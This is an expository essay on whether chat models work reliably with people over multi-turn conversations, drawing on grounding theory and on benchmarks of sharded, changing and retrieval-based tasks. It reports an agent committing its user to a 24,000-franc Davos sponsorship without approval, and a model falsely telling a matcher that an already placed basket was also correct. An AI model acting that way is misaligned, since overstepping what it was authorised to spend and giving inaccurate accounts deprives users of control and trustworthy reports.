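# Working with AI Through Conversation: Whether Chat Models Are Reliable Partners in Solving Problems

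## What solving a problem together through conversation requires

People increasingly work through problems, such as planning a household budget, fixing a program or writing to a landlord, by talking to a chat model. They describe the task in ordinary language, the model replies, and the two revise the result over several turns (a turn is one message from either side). This is joint problem solving when both sides contribute to the result and adjust to each other's contributions. Psychologists and philosophers studied how people solve problems together for decades before chat models existed, and researchers now use many terms from that work to judge the models as partners.

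A chat model is a large language model that its developers have trained to answer messages. The underlying network computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far, and produces a reply by adding one fragment at a time. It learns to do this through pre-training on an enormous body of text. The network usually keeps nothing between turns, so the surrounding program feeds it the conversation so far each time the person writes.

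Further training then makes some outputs more likely than others, roughly to match what people value, as Almotahari (2025) describes it in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. In a common version, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their picks, and developers adjust the model until its replies score higher. Each score is for a single reply. Suppose someone writes "find me a hotel in York for Friday". One reply lists three hotels, and another asks which Friday and what budget. The list looks more finished, and the benefit of asking would only show a turn or two later, after the rating. So this kind of training probably pushes a model to answer at once and guess whatever the person left out. This isn't inevitable, since developers can also score whole conversations. But Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026),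 in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, list several patterns that hinder mutual understanding, including treating the exchange as a single turn, replying at too much length, and leaving the person to do most of the work of staying aligned.

### How people make sure they have understood each other

The standard account of how people do that work together comes from the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991). Their *Grounding in Communication* starts from common ground, which is what both partners know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. Grounding is the process of adding to common ground through checks and signals that confirm something said has been understood.

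Two friends, Ruth and Dan, are planning a trip by text message. Ruth writes, "Early train to York on Friday?" Dan writes back, "early as in the 7.10?" Ruth answers, "god no, the 9.40", and Dan replies, "ok 9.40. I'll get tickets if you find us a hotel."

Ruth's opening message is a proposal, but in Clark and Brennan's terms it is only a presentation, because she doesn't yet know whether Dan will take her words as she means them. Dan's question is a check. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in: he hasn't noticed the message, he has noticed it, he has heard the words correctly, or he has understood what the speaker meant. Dan has understood most of the message, but he has only heard the word "early" and doesn't know what Ruth meant by it. Ruth's answer is a repair, a move that corrects a misunderstanding or, as here, prevents one. Dan accepts by repeating the time and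 moving on to the tickets, and only then has Ruth succeeded in proposing the 9.40.

Clark and Brennan argue that people ordinarily look for positive evidence of understanding, rather than assuming it unless they notice trouble. Ruth would look for evidence that Dan has understood her, commonly an acknowledgement ("ok"), continued attention, or a fitting next turn, such as an answer after a question. The fitting next turn is especially useful because it shows understanding while moving the conversation forward. If every "ok" needed its own "ok", the exchange would never end. Text messages remove most of the evidence that comes from watching someone's face, so people rely more on the next turn.

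A chat model nearly always produces a fitting next turn, so a fitting turn is weaker evidence that it has understood. The list of three hotels would be good evidence of understanding if it came from a friend, but the model's list would have the same form whether it had the right Friday or assumed one.

Under Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion, both partners must believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, but the understanding never has to be perfect. Dan needs to know the exact train because he is about to pay for tickets. If they were only deciding whether to take Friday off work, "early" would have been enough.

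Ruth could have avoided the detour by typing the time in the first place. But under Clark and Brennan's principle of least collaborative effort, partners try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. This principle replaces an older view that speakers ought to produce messages the listener can understand without help, as Ruth did not. It often takes less work to send something rough and let the other person help finish it, especially when the speaker is in a hurry or doesn't know what the listener knows. The work shrinks further when pairs keep referring to the same things, because they settle on ever shorter names for them.

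People may not really be that considerate. Davies (2006) compared this principle with its rivals on coded dialogue and found more support for the idea that each speaker tries to save their own effort. Ruth's message fits either account, since she saved herself a few keystrokes and Dan had to send a message in reply. Either way, people come to a model in the habit of sending rough first versions, which works well only when their partner asks what they mean.

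### What partners build together, and what holds them to it

Grounding explains how single messages get across, but solving a problem also requires the partners to share an understanding of the whole problem. The usual reference is *The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving*, in which Roschelle and Teasley (1995) define collaboration as coordinated activity that results from "a continued attempt to construct and maintain a shared conception of a problem". They distinguish this from dividing up the labour. Dan and Ruth are only dividing it up when he buys the tickets while she looks for a hotel, but they are collaborating in the strict sense when they work out together whether they can afford a second night.

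They call this shared conception the joint problem space, and it has four parts. For the trip, these would be the goal (a weekend away for under £300), the current state (tickets bought, hotels full on Saturday), the actions the partners could take (change the dates, stay outside the city), and the links between these (if Saturday is full, they could go on Thursday instead). Partners have to introduce and accept knowledge in this space, watch for signs that their understandings have diverged, and repair any divergence that gets in the way.

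Roschelle and Teasley worked this out by closely studying one pair, two fifteen-year-old boys who were trying to reproduce the motion of a ball in a physics simulation. For one stretch the boys kept talking but stopped working together. One reported what he was doing with the mouse while the other puzzled over how to tell initial speed from acceleration, and each was mostly talking to himself. They started working together again when one asked whether the ball was going up too slowly or too fast, and the other answered. This was a single pair, and one of the most collaborative the researchers had studied, so it can't show how often such drift occurs, but it does show that people can trade remarks about the same problem without sharing a conception of it. The same could happen with a chat model. A person who explains a task over several messages supplies the goal, the current state and the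 options piece by piece, and has to hope that the model combines them into a single understanding of the task.

Working together depends on what partners intend as well as what they know. The philosopher Michael Bratman called the fullest form of acting together shared cooperative activity. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) gives its three defining features. Mutual responsiveness means that each partner adjusts to what the other does and intends. If Dan can only get seats on a later train, Ruth looks for a hotel with a late check-in. Commitment to the joint activity means that both aim to make the trip happen. Commitment to mutual support means that if Dan's bank refuses his card, Ruth buys the tickets, although that was his job. Hoffman notes that Bratman weakened this last requirement, so that partners need only be ready to help in at least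 some circumstances.

Bratman restates his account in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022), again using a trip as the example. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston when each intends that they go together, and intends this to happen partly through the other's own intention. Throwing the other person into the boot of the car would therefore not count. Their detailed plans must also mesh, and each must respond to the other along the way. Each person's intention persists as long as the other's does, and all of this is largely out in the open between them. Bratman presents these conditions as sufficient for acting together but does not claim they are necessary, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function.

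### Whether a model can be a "partner"

That allowance matters in the dispute over whether the word "partner" fits a chat model. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability, argues that current systems form no shared intentions, have no commitments and cannot take part in common knowledge. In Yao's account, they create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity by adjusting their output to feedback, breaking a goal into steps and carrying context from turn to turn. Users respond by trusting them more and checking them less. Most of Yao's cases concern agents, which act through software tools as well as replying. In one case, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

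Almotahari reaches a similar conclusion on moral grounds. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act on it. Almotahari argues that respect within a joint undertaking demands respect in return, and that because we don't owe language models this respect, they can't have had it for us and so aren't cooperative speakers. Other recent work supports parts of this view. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that the models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026), which scored nearly 27,000 conversations, concludes that a model can reproduce the signals of cooperation while the human does the cooperative work.

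The functional reply is that what matters in a partner is coordination. Almotahari states this view fairly, using an example from Freiman and Miller. An airport announcement informs passengers in the same way whether a clerk or a computer produces it, so it is hard to see why the clerk's beliefs and intentions should matter to what the passengers learn. Bratman's allowance for other mechanisms also supports this view, but only partly, because he was writing about people and the work in question includes keeping to a plan and helping when it goes wrong. Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) take a middle position in *Quasi-Sociality*. They suggest that exchanges with artificial systems may be neither mere tool use nor properly social, and that future models might be "junior participants" in lopsided joint actions.

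Almotahari's argument seems the least relevant to reliability because it concerns moral standing, and a model with no moral standing could still book the right train.

[Correction: the paragraph above came out garbled. It should read: "Almotahari's argument has the least bearing on reliability, because it turns on moral standing, and a model could lack all standing and still book the right train."]

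Yao's argument bears on reliability more directly. A friend's commitment gives Ruth some reason to expect sensible behaviour in situations neither of them foresaw, whereas she can judge a model only by its record, which may not cover the new case. Yet a human assistant with the best intentions could also have overspent at Davos. On Yao's own analysis, the problem there was that the agent didn't ask its user to approve the sponsorship, a check that both sides of the dispute can call for.

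*Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* (2023) makes a different complaint, that the word "collaboration" hides the people whose labour went into the system, many of them in the Global South. It argues that "tool" or "instrument" would be more accurate and fairer. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but it leaves open how well the system works.

Vishwarupe, Jirotka and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, offer a more practical test by asking who has to fix what goes wrong. In one-shot assistance, the person corrects the output afterwards. In weak collaboration, there are many turns, but the person still has to find the problem and steer the model back. In grounded collaboration, the system helps reveal assumptions and misunderstandings. The scheme is based on 16 interviews with practitioners, so it doesn't show how common each kind is.

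### Three questions inside "reliable partner"

Whether a model is a reliable partner depends on three questions that can have different answers: whether the model is right, whether the conversation carries the needed information both ways, and whether the person and the model do better together than either would alone. A model may give the correct price of a real hotel and still fail Ruth because she never mentioned her dog and was never asked. She also needs to know the assumptions behind the answer and how uncertain it is. Even a correct answer to a well-explained request doesn't help if the person rejects it.

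Researchers judge the joint result by two standards. Augmentation means that the person and the model together do better than the person alone (J > H, where J is the pair's score and H is the person's). Synergy means that they do better together than either does alone (J > max(H, M), where M is the model's score).

Suppose a person alone answers 60 of 100 tax questions correctly, a model alone answers 80, and the pair answers 74. The person gains 14 correct answers by working with the model, which is augmentation. There is no synergy, because the pair did not do better than the model alone. If a newer model scores 95 alone and the pair scores 90, the person gains 30 correct answers, but there is still no synergy.

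Which standard matters depends on the decision. Someone who must do the work and answer for it personally will care most about augmentation. Someone deciding whether to involve a person at all needs to know about synergy, which human-AI teams did not achieve on average in the experiments Poelitz and colleagues cite.

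## How models lose track of a task explained over several turns

People explain a task piece by piece partly to save effort, but also because some details occur to them only later. Ruth may not think to mention the dog until the model suggests a hotel that bans dogs, and she may have no budget in mind until she sees some prices. Even people who know everything at the start leave things out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which hired participants had complete questions in front of them to ask a chat model. They passed on the whole question only 34% of the time.

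Most tests of chat models supply the full task at once. A model can therefore get the top score on such a test and still do badly when a user gives it the same facts over five messages.

### One instruction, cut into pieces

Laban and colleagues measured that difference. They took about 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into "shards", short messages that each carry one piece of information. The first shard always gives the general aim. A second language model simulates the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn. It picks the shard that best fits the conversation so far, so if the model asks a question, the simulator can answer with the relevant shard. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the shards run out.

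One example comes from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 in 5 hours. In the sharded version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In later messages, the user adds that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

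Suppose a model answers as soon as it can do a sum. After the fourth message it has a rate and a target, and 60 ÷ 20 gives 3 hours. Nobody has mentioned melting, so the model has in effect assumed there isn't any. Then the fifth message arrives. A model that started again would get 5 hours. A model that patched its old answer might work out that 24 snowballs melt during the 3 hours, and that Jay needs another 1.2 hours to replace them, making 4.2 hours in total. But snowballs go on melting during the extra 1.2 hours, so the patch needs a patch of its own. The corrections would reach the right answer only if they went on for ever:

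3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 5

Two comparisons show how much scores drop when an instruction arrives over several turns. In the "full" version, the model gets the original instruction in one message. In the "concat" version, it gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. Cutting up an instruction also rewords it, and the concat version tests whether the new wording is what lowers scores. The wording was mostly not the cause, since models given the list kept an average of 95.1% of their full score. Three of the smaller models kept only 86% to 92%, so weaker models do perform worse after changes of wording that keep the meaning the same.

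The scoring favored the sharded conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that each conversation gets the score of its best answer. A model that answers 3 hours and then 5 hours gets full marks if either is correct, whereas a model given the full instruction has only one try.

### How much the models lost

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, arithmetic, captioning tables and summarising documents. They ran every instruction ten times in each version, which came to more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, and the average drop was 39%.

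They also describe the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%. That is a loss of only 28%, which differs from the 39% because the two figures average different things. For the 39%, they calculated the share of its full score that each model lost on each task, then averaged those shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8 to 36.3 on software commands, a loss of 63%, and from 31.2 to 24.9 on summaries, a loss of 20%. The two percentages have equal weight in the average, though the first loss is about ten times as large in points. The 90% seems to be a round figure for the tasks that models find easy. It can't be an average over all six tasks, because even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model overall, averaged only 78.

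An average can fall in very different ways, so Laban and colleagues split the loss in two. Take the scores S from ten runs of one instruction, each between 0 and 100. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of S, roughly what the model manages on a good run. Unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one:

U = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

They then average both measures over all the instructions.

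A model's average score on ten jobs could fall from 90 to 60 in different ways. It might do six of the jobs perfectly every time and fail the other four every time, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. Or it might succeed at nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten, which gives an aptitude of 90 and an unreliability of 90. The first model is at least predictable, and its user soon learns to avoid the four jobs it fails, whereas the second may fail at a job it did the day before.

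When instructions arrived in pieces, the models mostly became more erratic. Their aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a good run and a bad one on the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Stronger models were more reliable than weaker ones when they got the whole task at once, but not when they got it in pieces.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next fragment of text, did not make GPT-4o reliable in sharded conversations. It cut unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received the full instruction, but in sharded conversations about 30 points remained even with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulator. Some randomness survives at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Extra reasoning before each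 reply didn't help either, as the two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

Laban and colleagues also tested larger pieces, since cutting an instruction into the smallest possible ones may seem unfair. They took 31 instructions with eight shards each and spread the shards over one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two, and reached 71 with eight. These instructions were unusually complicated, since most in the main test had only three to five shards. Splitting a simpler request into two messages might do less harm.

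All of these models are old by now, and newer ones seem to cope better with at least the easy cases. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) includes a test in which the person holds back some facts and supplies them in two later messages. GPT 5.5 solved 96.0% of GSM8K problems this way, against 99.0% when it had everything at once. In the earlier study, GPT-4.1 dropped from 91.7% to 70.7% on problems from the same collection. The two studies split and scored the problems differently, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough that some of it is probably real progress. But on BrowseComp+, a set of questions that take a lot of searching to answer, GPT 5.5 still fell from 65% to 46% when information arrived late in the same way.

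### Why early answers stick

Laban and colleagues examined their conversations and propose four causes, one of which is that models answer too soon. In the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model made its first attempt within the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer on the first turn. This fits the suspicion that training on single replies rewards giving a finished-looking answer over asking a question.

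A model also relies on its own earlier attempts. In three of the four tasks where length was measured, each new attempt was longer than the last, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. The model probably keeps parts of old answers that were based on wrong guesses and adds new parts around them, much as in the patched snowball sum.

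Models also give less weight to the middle turns than to the first and last. In the summary task, the simulated person provided documents in batches. By the eighth turn, 20% of the model's citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for turns two and three. If someone mentions the dog in the third of eight messages, the final plan may leave it out.

The last cause is wordiness. On five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored 10% to 50% higher than those with the longest. Laban and colleagues suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which then get mixed up with what the person asked for.

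The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. The comparison of long and short replies is fairly well controlled, because it uses runs of the same model on the same instruction. The comparison of early and late answers pools different instructions, so some of the gap may exist because the problems that models answered early were harder to begin with. Nobody made a model wait and then measured the improvement, which would have settled the question.

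### When the person changes the task

The simulated person in these conversations only adds information, but real people also correct themselves and move on to something else. Tack and colleagues built a test that covers all three behaviors. They describe what a person wants at any moment as a task plus a set of details, only some of which the model has been told. In a reveal, the person supplies a missing detail, as when someone looking for a restaurant in New York mentions that she is vegan. In a revision, she changes a detail she has already given, as when she asks for Brooklyn instead. In a switch, she changes the task but keeps some of the details, as when she has found the restaurant and wants to book a table there.

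The researchers built each conversation backwards. They made an existing problem with a known answer the final state of the conversation, then invented earlier turns that could lead up to it. For a revision, they replaced one correct value with a wrong one, which the person later corrects. For a switch, they invented an earlier question set in the same situation and checked that its extra details didn't affect the final answer. Jay's problem, for example, could open with a question about how many snowballs melt in an afternoon, with the melting rate given wrongly as 3 every 15 minutes. The person would then correct the rate to 2 and ask how long Jay would take to reach 60 snowballs. The answer is still 5 hours, so the original answer key works.

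In the main test, each conversation contained two reveals, two revisions and two switches, spread over up to seven messages. Tack and colleagues tested nine models on four sets of problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in two of those sets, GSM8K and SWE-Bench Verified. In SWE-Bench Verified, models have to repair real faults in software projects.

| Model | GSM8K, all at once | GSM8K, changing | SWE-Bench, all at once | SWE-Bench, changing |
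|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 | 82.0 | 72 | 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 | 83.0 | 80 | 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 86 | 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 82.0 | 86 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 76 | 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 84 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 | 75.5 | 82 | 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 86 | 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 | 73.5 | 56 | 0 |

All nine models lost between 16 and 22 points on arithmetic that they could solve almost perfectly. The software results vary far more, and they need some care because there were only 50 problems. GPT 5.5's fall from 86% to 80% amounts to three problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall amounts to one.

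The three zeros come from a limit in the test. Each model could make 100 tool calls per turn, where a tool call is a single command such as opening a file or running a program. GPT 5.1 and the others reached this limit before finishing. They used fewer than 4 in 100 calls to run or edit code, and the rest to search and read. The zeros are therefore poor evidence that the models misunderstood the person, though an unfinished repair is still useless to someone waiting for it. Tack and colleagues allowed 200 calls per turn for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 because those two hit the limit more often, which makes DeepSeek's unchanged 76% hard to compare with the other results.

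Explaining a task over several turns hurts models' performance more in school arithmetic than in software repair. This may be because much of a software problem is in the project's files, which the model can reread, whereas every number in a word problem comes from the conversation.

Switches caused most of the drop in accuracy. On GSM8K, GPT 5.5 scored 97.0% after two revisions alone and 87.5% after two switches alone. Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 to state what the person currently wanted at the end of every turn. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. A switch is hard because some of the old details still apply and others don't, and the person seldom says which. Models also did worse when more reveals or revisions came after the switch, because they then had to combine details from before and after it.

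The length of the conversation mattered much less. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5% when Tack and colleagues extended these to seven turns by having the person repeat things, but only 82.0% when they used the extra turns for further changes. A long chat about a stable task may therefore be safer than a short one in which the person keeps changing direction.

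People tend to change their requests over a long conversation. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (October 2026) compared conversations in which the person clarifies, rejects or revises something with matched single messages, across four kinds of task. It reports performance losses that can persist or even deepen as the conversation goes on.

Models differ in which changes they handle badly. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark from July, includes conversations in which the person revises a price several times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose performance had barely declined in the software test, reported a price that the person had already replaced. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier. Grok 4.5 had a different weakness, which suggests that remembering a fact and applying it throughout are separate skills. It remembered that the user owned a cat and warned that lilies are poisonous to cats,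 but then recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them.

Training seems to help with some of this. Tack and colleagues turned GSM8K problems into changing conversations and trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on them for fewer than 50 steps, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. Its score on changing conversations rose from 64% to 76%, and its score on ordinary problems didn't fall. The result is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one small model on arithmetic.

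### When the model also has to look things up

Many chat products search a collection of documents before each reply and pass what they find to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When a user explains a task piecemeal, a vague message can harm both the search and the reply, because it makes a poor search query as well as a poor instruction.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) adapted the sharding method to study this. They simulated 1.5 million conversations using ten models, seven search methods and 750 questions that require linking several facts. One question is who married a man who starred in *Marcus Welby, M.D.* (the answer is Barbra Streisand). The simulated person first asks who married someone, then adds that the man starred in something, and names the programme only in the third message. Few real people talk like this,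 but the example shows why search is difficult when the first message contains nothing that identifies the man.

The average loss was 11.7% when the search used everything the person had written so far, and 16.3% when it used only the latest message. Aptitude barely changed while unreliability rose by 47%, which matched the pattern in the earlier study.

Both losses are much smaller than 39%, though the tasks are too different to compare the figures directly. About 41% of the models' replies in the main version asked the person for clarification, so the models committed to an answer less often, which may have helped.

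Handa and Azad then separated the two kinds of harm. To isolate the effect of rewording, they compared the original question with a single message listing all its pieces. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, lost 11.7 points out of 100 from rewording alone. It regained 5.2 points in the full conversation, because searching again at every turn gave it more chances to find the right passage. Three methods that first use a language model to pick out the names and key terms in a query lost less than 3 points to rewording.

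Finding the right passages didn't solve the problem, however. Handa and Azad looked at cases where the search had found every passage it needed, both for the original question and over the course of the conversation. The conversations still scored 11.6 points lower, because the model failed to put together evidence that had arrived over several turns.

Some models held up well. Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized model from Google, lost only 0.7 points on average, although its results varied almost twice as much from run to run. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores in both conditions but lost 5.4 points. Llama-3.3-70B scored about 5 points higher than Gemma on complete questions but about the same in conversation. A model's rank on ordinary tests is therefore a weak guide to how well it will handle a task that a person explains gradually. GPT-5.6 Luna is the newest model in these studies, and stronger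 ones have come out since.

### Follow-up questions from real patients

All of these conversations used a program as a rough stand-in for a person. Munnangi and Savage (2026) used real people's questions in *ThReadMed-QA*. They collected 2,437 threads from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where doctors with verified credentials answer medical questions, and kept only threads in which the patient asked at least two follow-up questions and a professional answered every one. They then asked five models the patients' questions from 238 of these threads, in order. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each reply with the doctor's and scored it as right, partly right or wrong.

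GPT-5 averaged 75.2 out of 100 on the opening questions, 64.3 on the first follow-up and 59.0 on the second. Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell from 72.3 to 47.3 over the same three turns. In more than a quarter of its conversations, Haiku gave at least one fully correct reply and at least one completely wrong one, and a patient would have had no easy way to tell them apart.

Most of this decline probably came from harder follow-up questions, as Munnangi and Savage conclude, rather than from the same failure as before. They repeated the test with the models' earlier replies replaced by the doctors' own. If the models' earlier mistakes had been misleading them, this should have raised their scores. Instead, GPT-5's score on the second follow-up fell from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse. Only Claude Haiku improved reliably, by 3.6 points.

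Follow-ups may seem harder partly because the doctor's answers to them are harder to match. Some follow-ups are little more than a thank-you. The doctor replied to these by adding a warning about symptoms to watch for, and a model that only replied politely lost marks.

The same doubt applies to another of their results. After a wrong reply, GPT-5's next reply was wrong 38.6% of the time, compared with 6.3% after a correct one. Errors might be causing further errors, but a difficult case would also produce several wrong replies in a row. The study had no version in which the patient explained everything at once, so, unlike the sharded tests, it can't separate the effect of conversation from the difficulty of the questions. Declining scores over a real conversation therefore aren't enough to prove that a model has lost track of the task.

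### What restating the task recovers

If the trouble is that information arrives in pieces, repeating the earlier pieces might help. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways with GPT-4o, on four of the tasks. In the "recap" version, the conversation runs as usual, and then a last message tells the model that its earlier answers were wrong, lists every shard again and asks for another attempt. In the "snowball" version, every message repeats all the shards so far and adds a new one.

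GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the full instruction and 59.1 with the instruction in pieces. The recap raised the score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss, and snowballing raised it to 65.3, recovering about a fifth. The recap is less realistic for a product to automate, because the software can't know which message will be the last. Warning the model beforehand that the person might explain the task bit by bit improved performance by about 1%.

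The comparison with the concat version is more telling because GPT-4o received the same list of shards in both cases. It scored 90.9 when the list was the first message of a new conversation, and 76.6 when the list came at the end of an old one full of earlier guesses and abandoned answers.

Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT 5.5 on database queries. The model scored 80% when it got the task all at once and 65% after two switches of task. When the simulator added to each message an exact statement of what the person currently wanted, the model scored 75%. So part of the loss comes from misjudging what the person wants, and part remains even when the model is told. In the retrieval study, a recap recovered all or nearly all of the loss for the three search methods that pick out key terms first, and between 7% and 39% of it for the others.

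Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new chat when a conversation has gone wrong, and to put everything in the first message, instead of continuing to argue with the model. Some programmers who use the coding tool Cursor already do this routinely. The model can list everything the user has told it so far, ready to paste into the new chat. Reading the list first is worthwhile, because a guess the model made in the old conversation can easily appear there as something the user asked for.

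## How people and models reach, miss and repair shared understanding

A simulated person who hands over facts one at a time can show whether a model combines them, but not whether two partners come to mean the same thing by the same words, because that depends on what both of them do. Psychologists have long used a matching game to study how partners reach that shared meaning, and researchers have recently had chat models play it.

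### How two people settle on a name

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, seated eight pairs of students with a screen between the two partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing a tangram, which is a figure made of simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to put their own cards in that order by talking with the director. Each pair played six rounds, with a new order every time.

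One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it just "the ice skater". Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards.

Matchers helped produce these names. When one director called a figure "the rabbit" and the matcher answered only with a doubtful "uh", the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. In the simplest exchanges, the director named the figure and the matcher said okay. These made up only 18% of placements in the first round but 84% in the last. In an older experiment that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite, speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

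Directors' descriptions got shorter within a round partly because fewer cards remained to tell apart, and the last one hardly needed describing. In the first round, each description was on average 4.6 words shorter than the one before. In the sixth round, each was only 0.4 words shorter, although the cards ran out just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by then the pairs were relying on names they had both accepted. The drop was probably also smaller in part because an eight-word description has less room to shrink than a forty-word one.

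Psychologists call this reuse of a partner's words lexical entrainment. They call the temporary agreement behind it, such as seeing this figure as an ice skater, a conceptual pact. Outsiders benefit less from a pact, even if they hear every word. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark in which some people listened to the game and arranged the cards but could not speak. The matchers who could speak made almost no mistakes. Those who listened from the start got about 80% right in the first round and 90% by the fourth, while those who started listening in the third round got only 68% to 73%.

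Wang and colleagues tested seven chat models that accept pictures in the role of listener. The models read transcripts of ten pairs of students matching pictures of dogs and baskets, which the students had done without error. The larger commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, depending on the round. Reading the earlier rounds didn't consistently help them. These models are old, and some of their errors may come from misreading the pictures, since the arrangement of the pictures also affected their scores.

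### When one of the two is a model

A model that only listens can't ask questions, so a fairer test lets it take part in the conversation. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, did this with 89 pairs, in every combination of person and model. The director described 12 baskets, chosen because they have no ready-made names, and the matcher had to pick them out of a set with a few extras. The partners typed freely and kept the same roles for four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off to make it answer quickly.

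| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Change in accuracy per round (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | −1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | −5.3 |

The fall of 1.1 points is too small to distinguish from no change. Human pairs started at about 80% and finished above 90%. Pairs in which the model directed a person started slightly higher, at 85%, but lost 15.3 points a round, which comes to about 46 points by the fourth round.

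The transcripts suggest two causes. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or described a different basket. It also kept changing its descriptions, so the matcher couldn't rely on a familiar name. In one game, the matcher objected that a basket "was already placed". The model replied "Got it" and said the basket was also correct for the new position, which caused another error. Some matchers asked clarifying questions early on and then seemed to give up. The study doesn't separate the two causes, and the first is a problem with keeping track of a list rather than with agreeing on words.

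When a person directed the model, the pair typed far more than any other kind of pair, partly because the model kept asking for confirmation. One director described a basket as a rabbit with red eyes. GPT-5.2 asked whether it had little feet, and the director used the word "feet" in later rounds. By the fourth round the director had dropped the red eyes, but the model mentioned them again in its confirmation.

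Zeng and colleagues measured the reuse of words with a score they call lexical overlap. For each basket, it compares the current description with the one from the round before, counting only content words and ignoring words like "the" and "with":

overlap = content words shared with the previous description ÷ content words in the current description

Suppose a director says "scary brown rodent with whiskers" in one round and "scary rodent" in the next. Both words of the new description were in the old one, so the overlap is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. If the director says "small brown animal" instead, the overlap is 1 ÷ 3. Repeating the entire first description would also score 1, so a high overlap shows an efficient shared name only if the descriptions also get shorter. Human pairs kept their overlap above 50% while using fewer words each round. Pairs of models had an overlap of at least 60%, but they started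 with about three times as many words as human pairs and never shortened their descriptions.

The experiment leaves open how a model would do with its reasoning switched on. Zeng and colleagues tried three levels of reasoning, but only in games between two copies of GPT-5.2, and they ran each level at most twice. Those pairs got 92% to 100% of the baskets correct in the fourth round, compared with 77% for pairs without reasoning. The researchers see no sign of growing common ground in this, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But the pairs had started at 92% or above, so they had little room to improve, and they avoided the decline. Reasoning might also prevent much of the collapse with human matchers, especially the part that came from losing the order of the baskets, but one or two runs per level are too few to tell.

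### Why copies of a model understand each other

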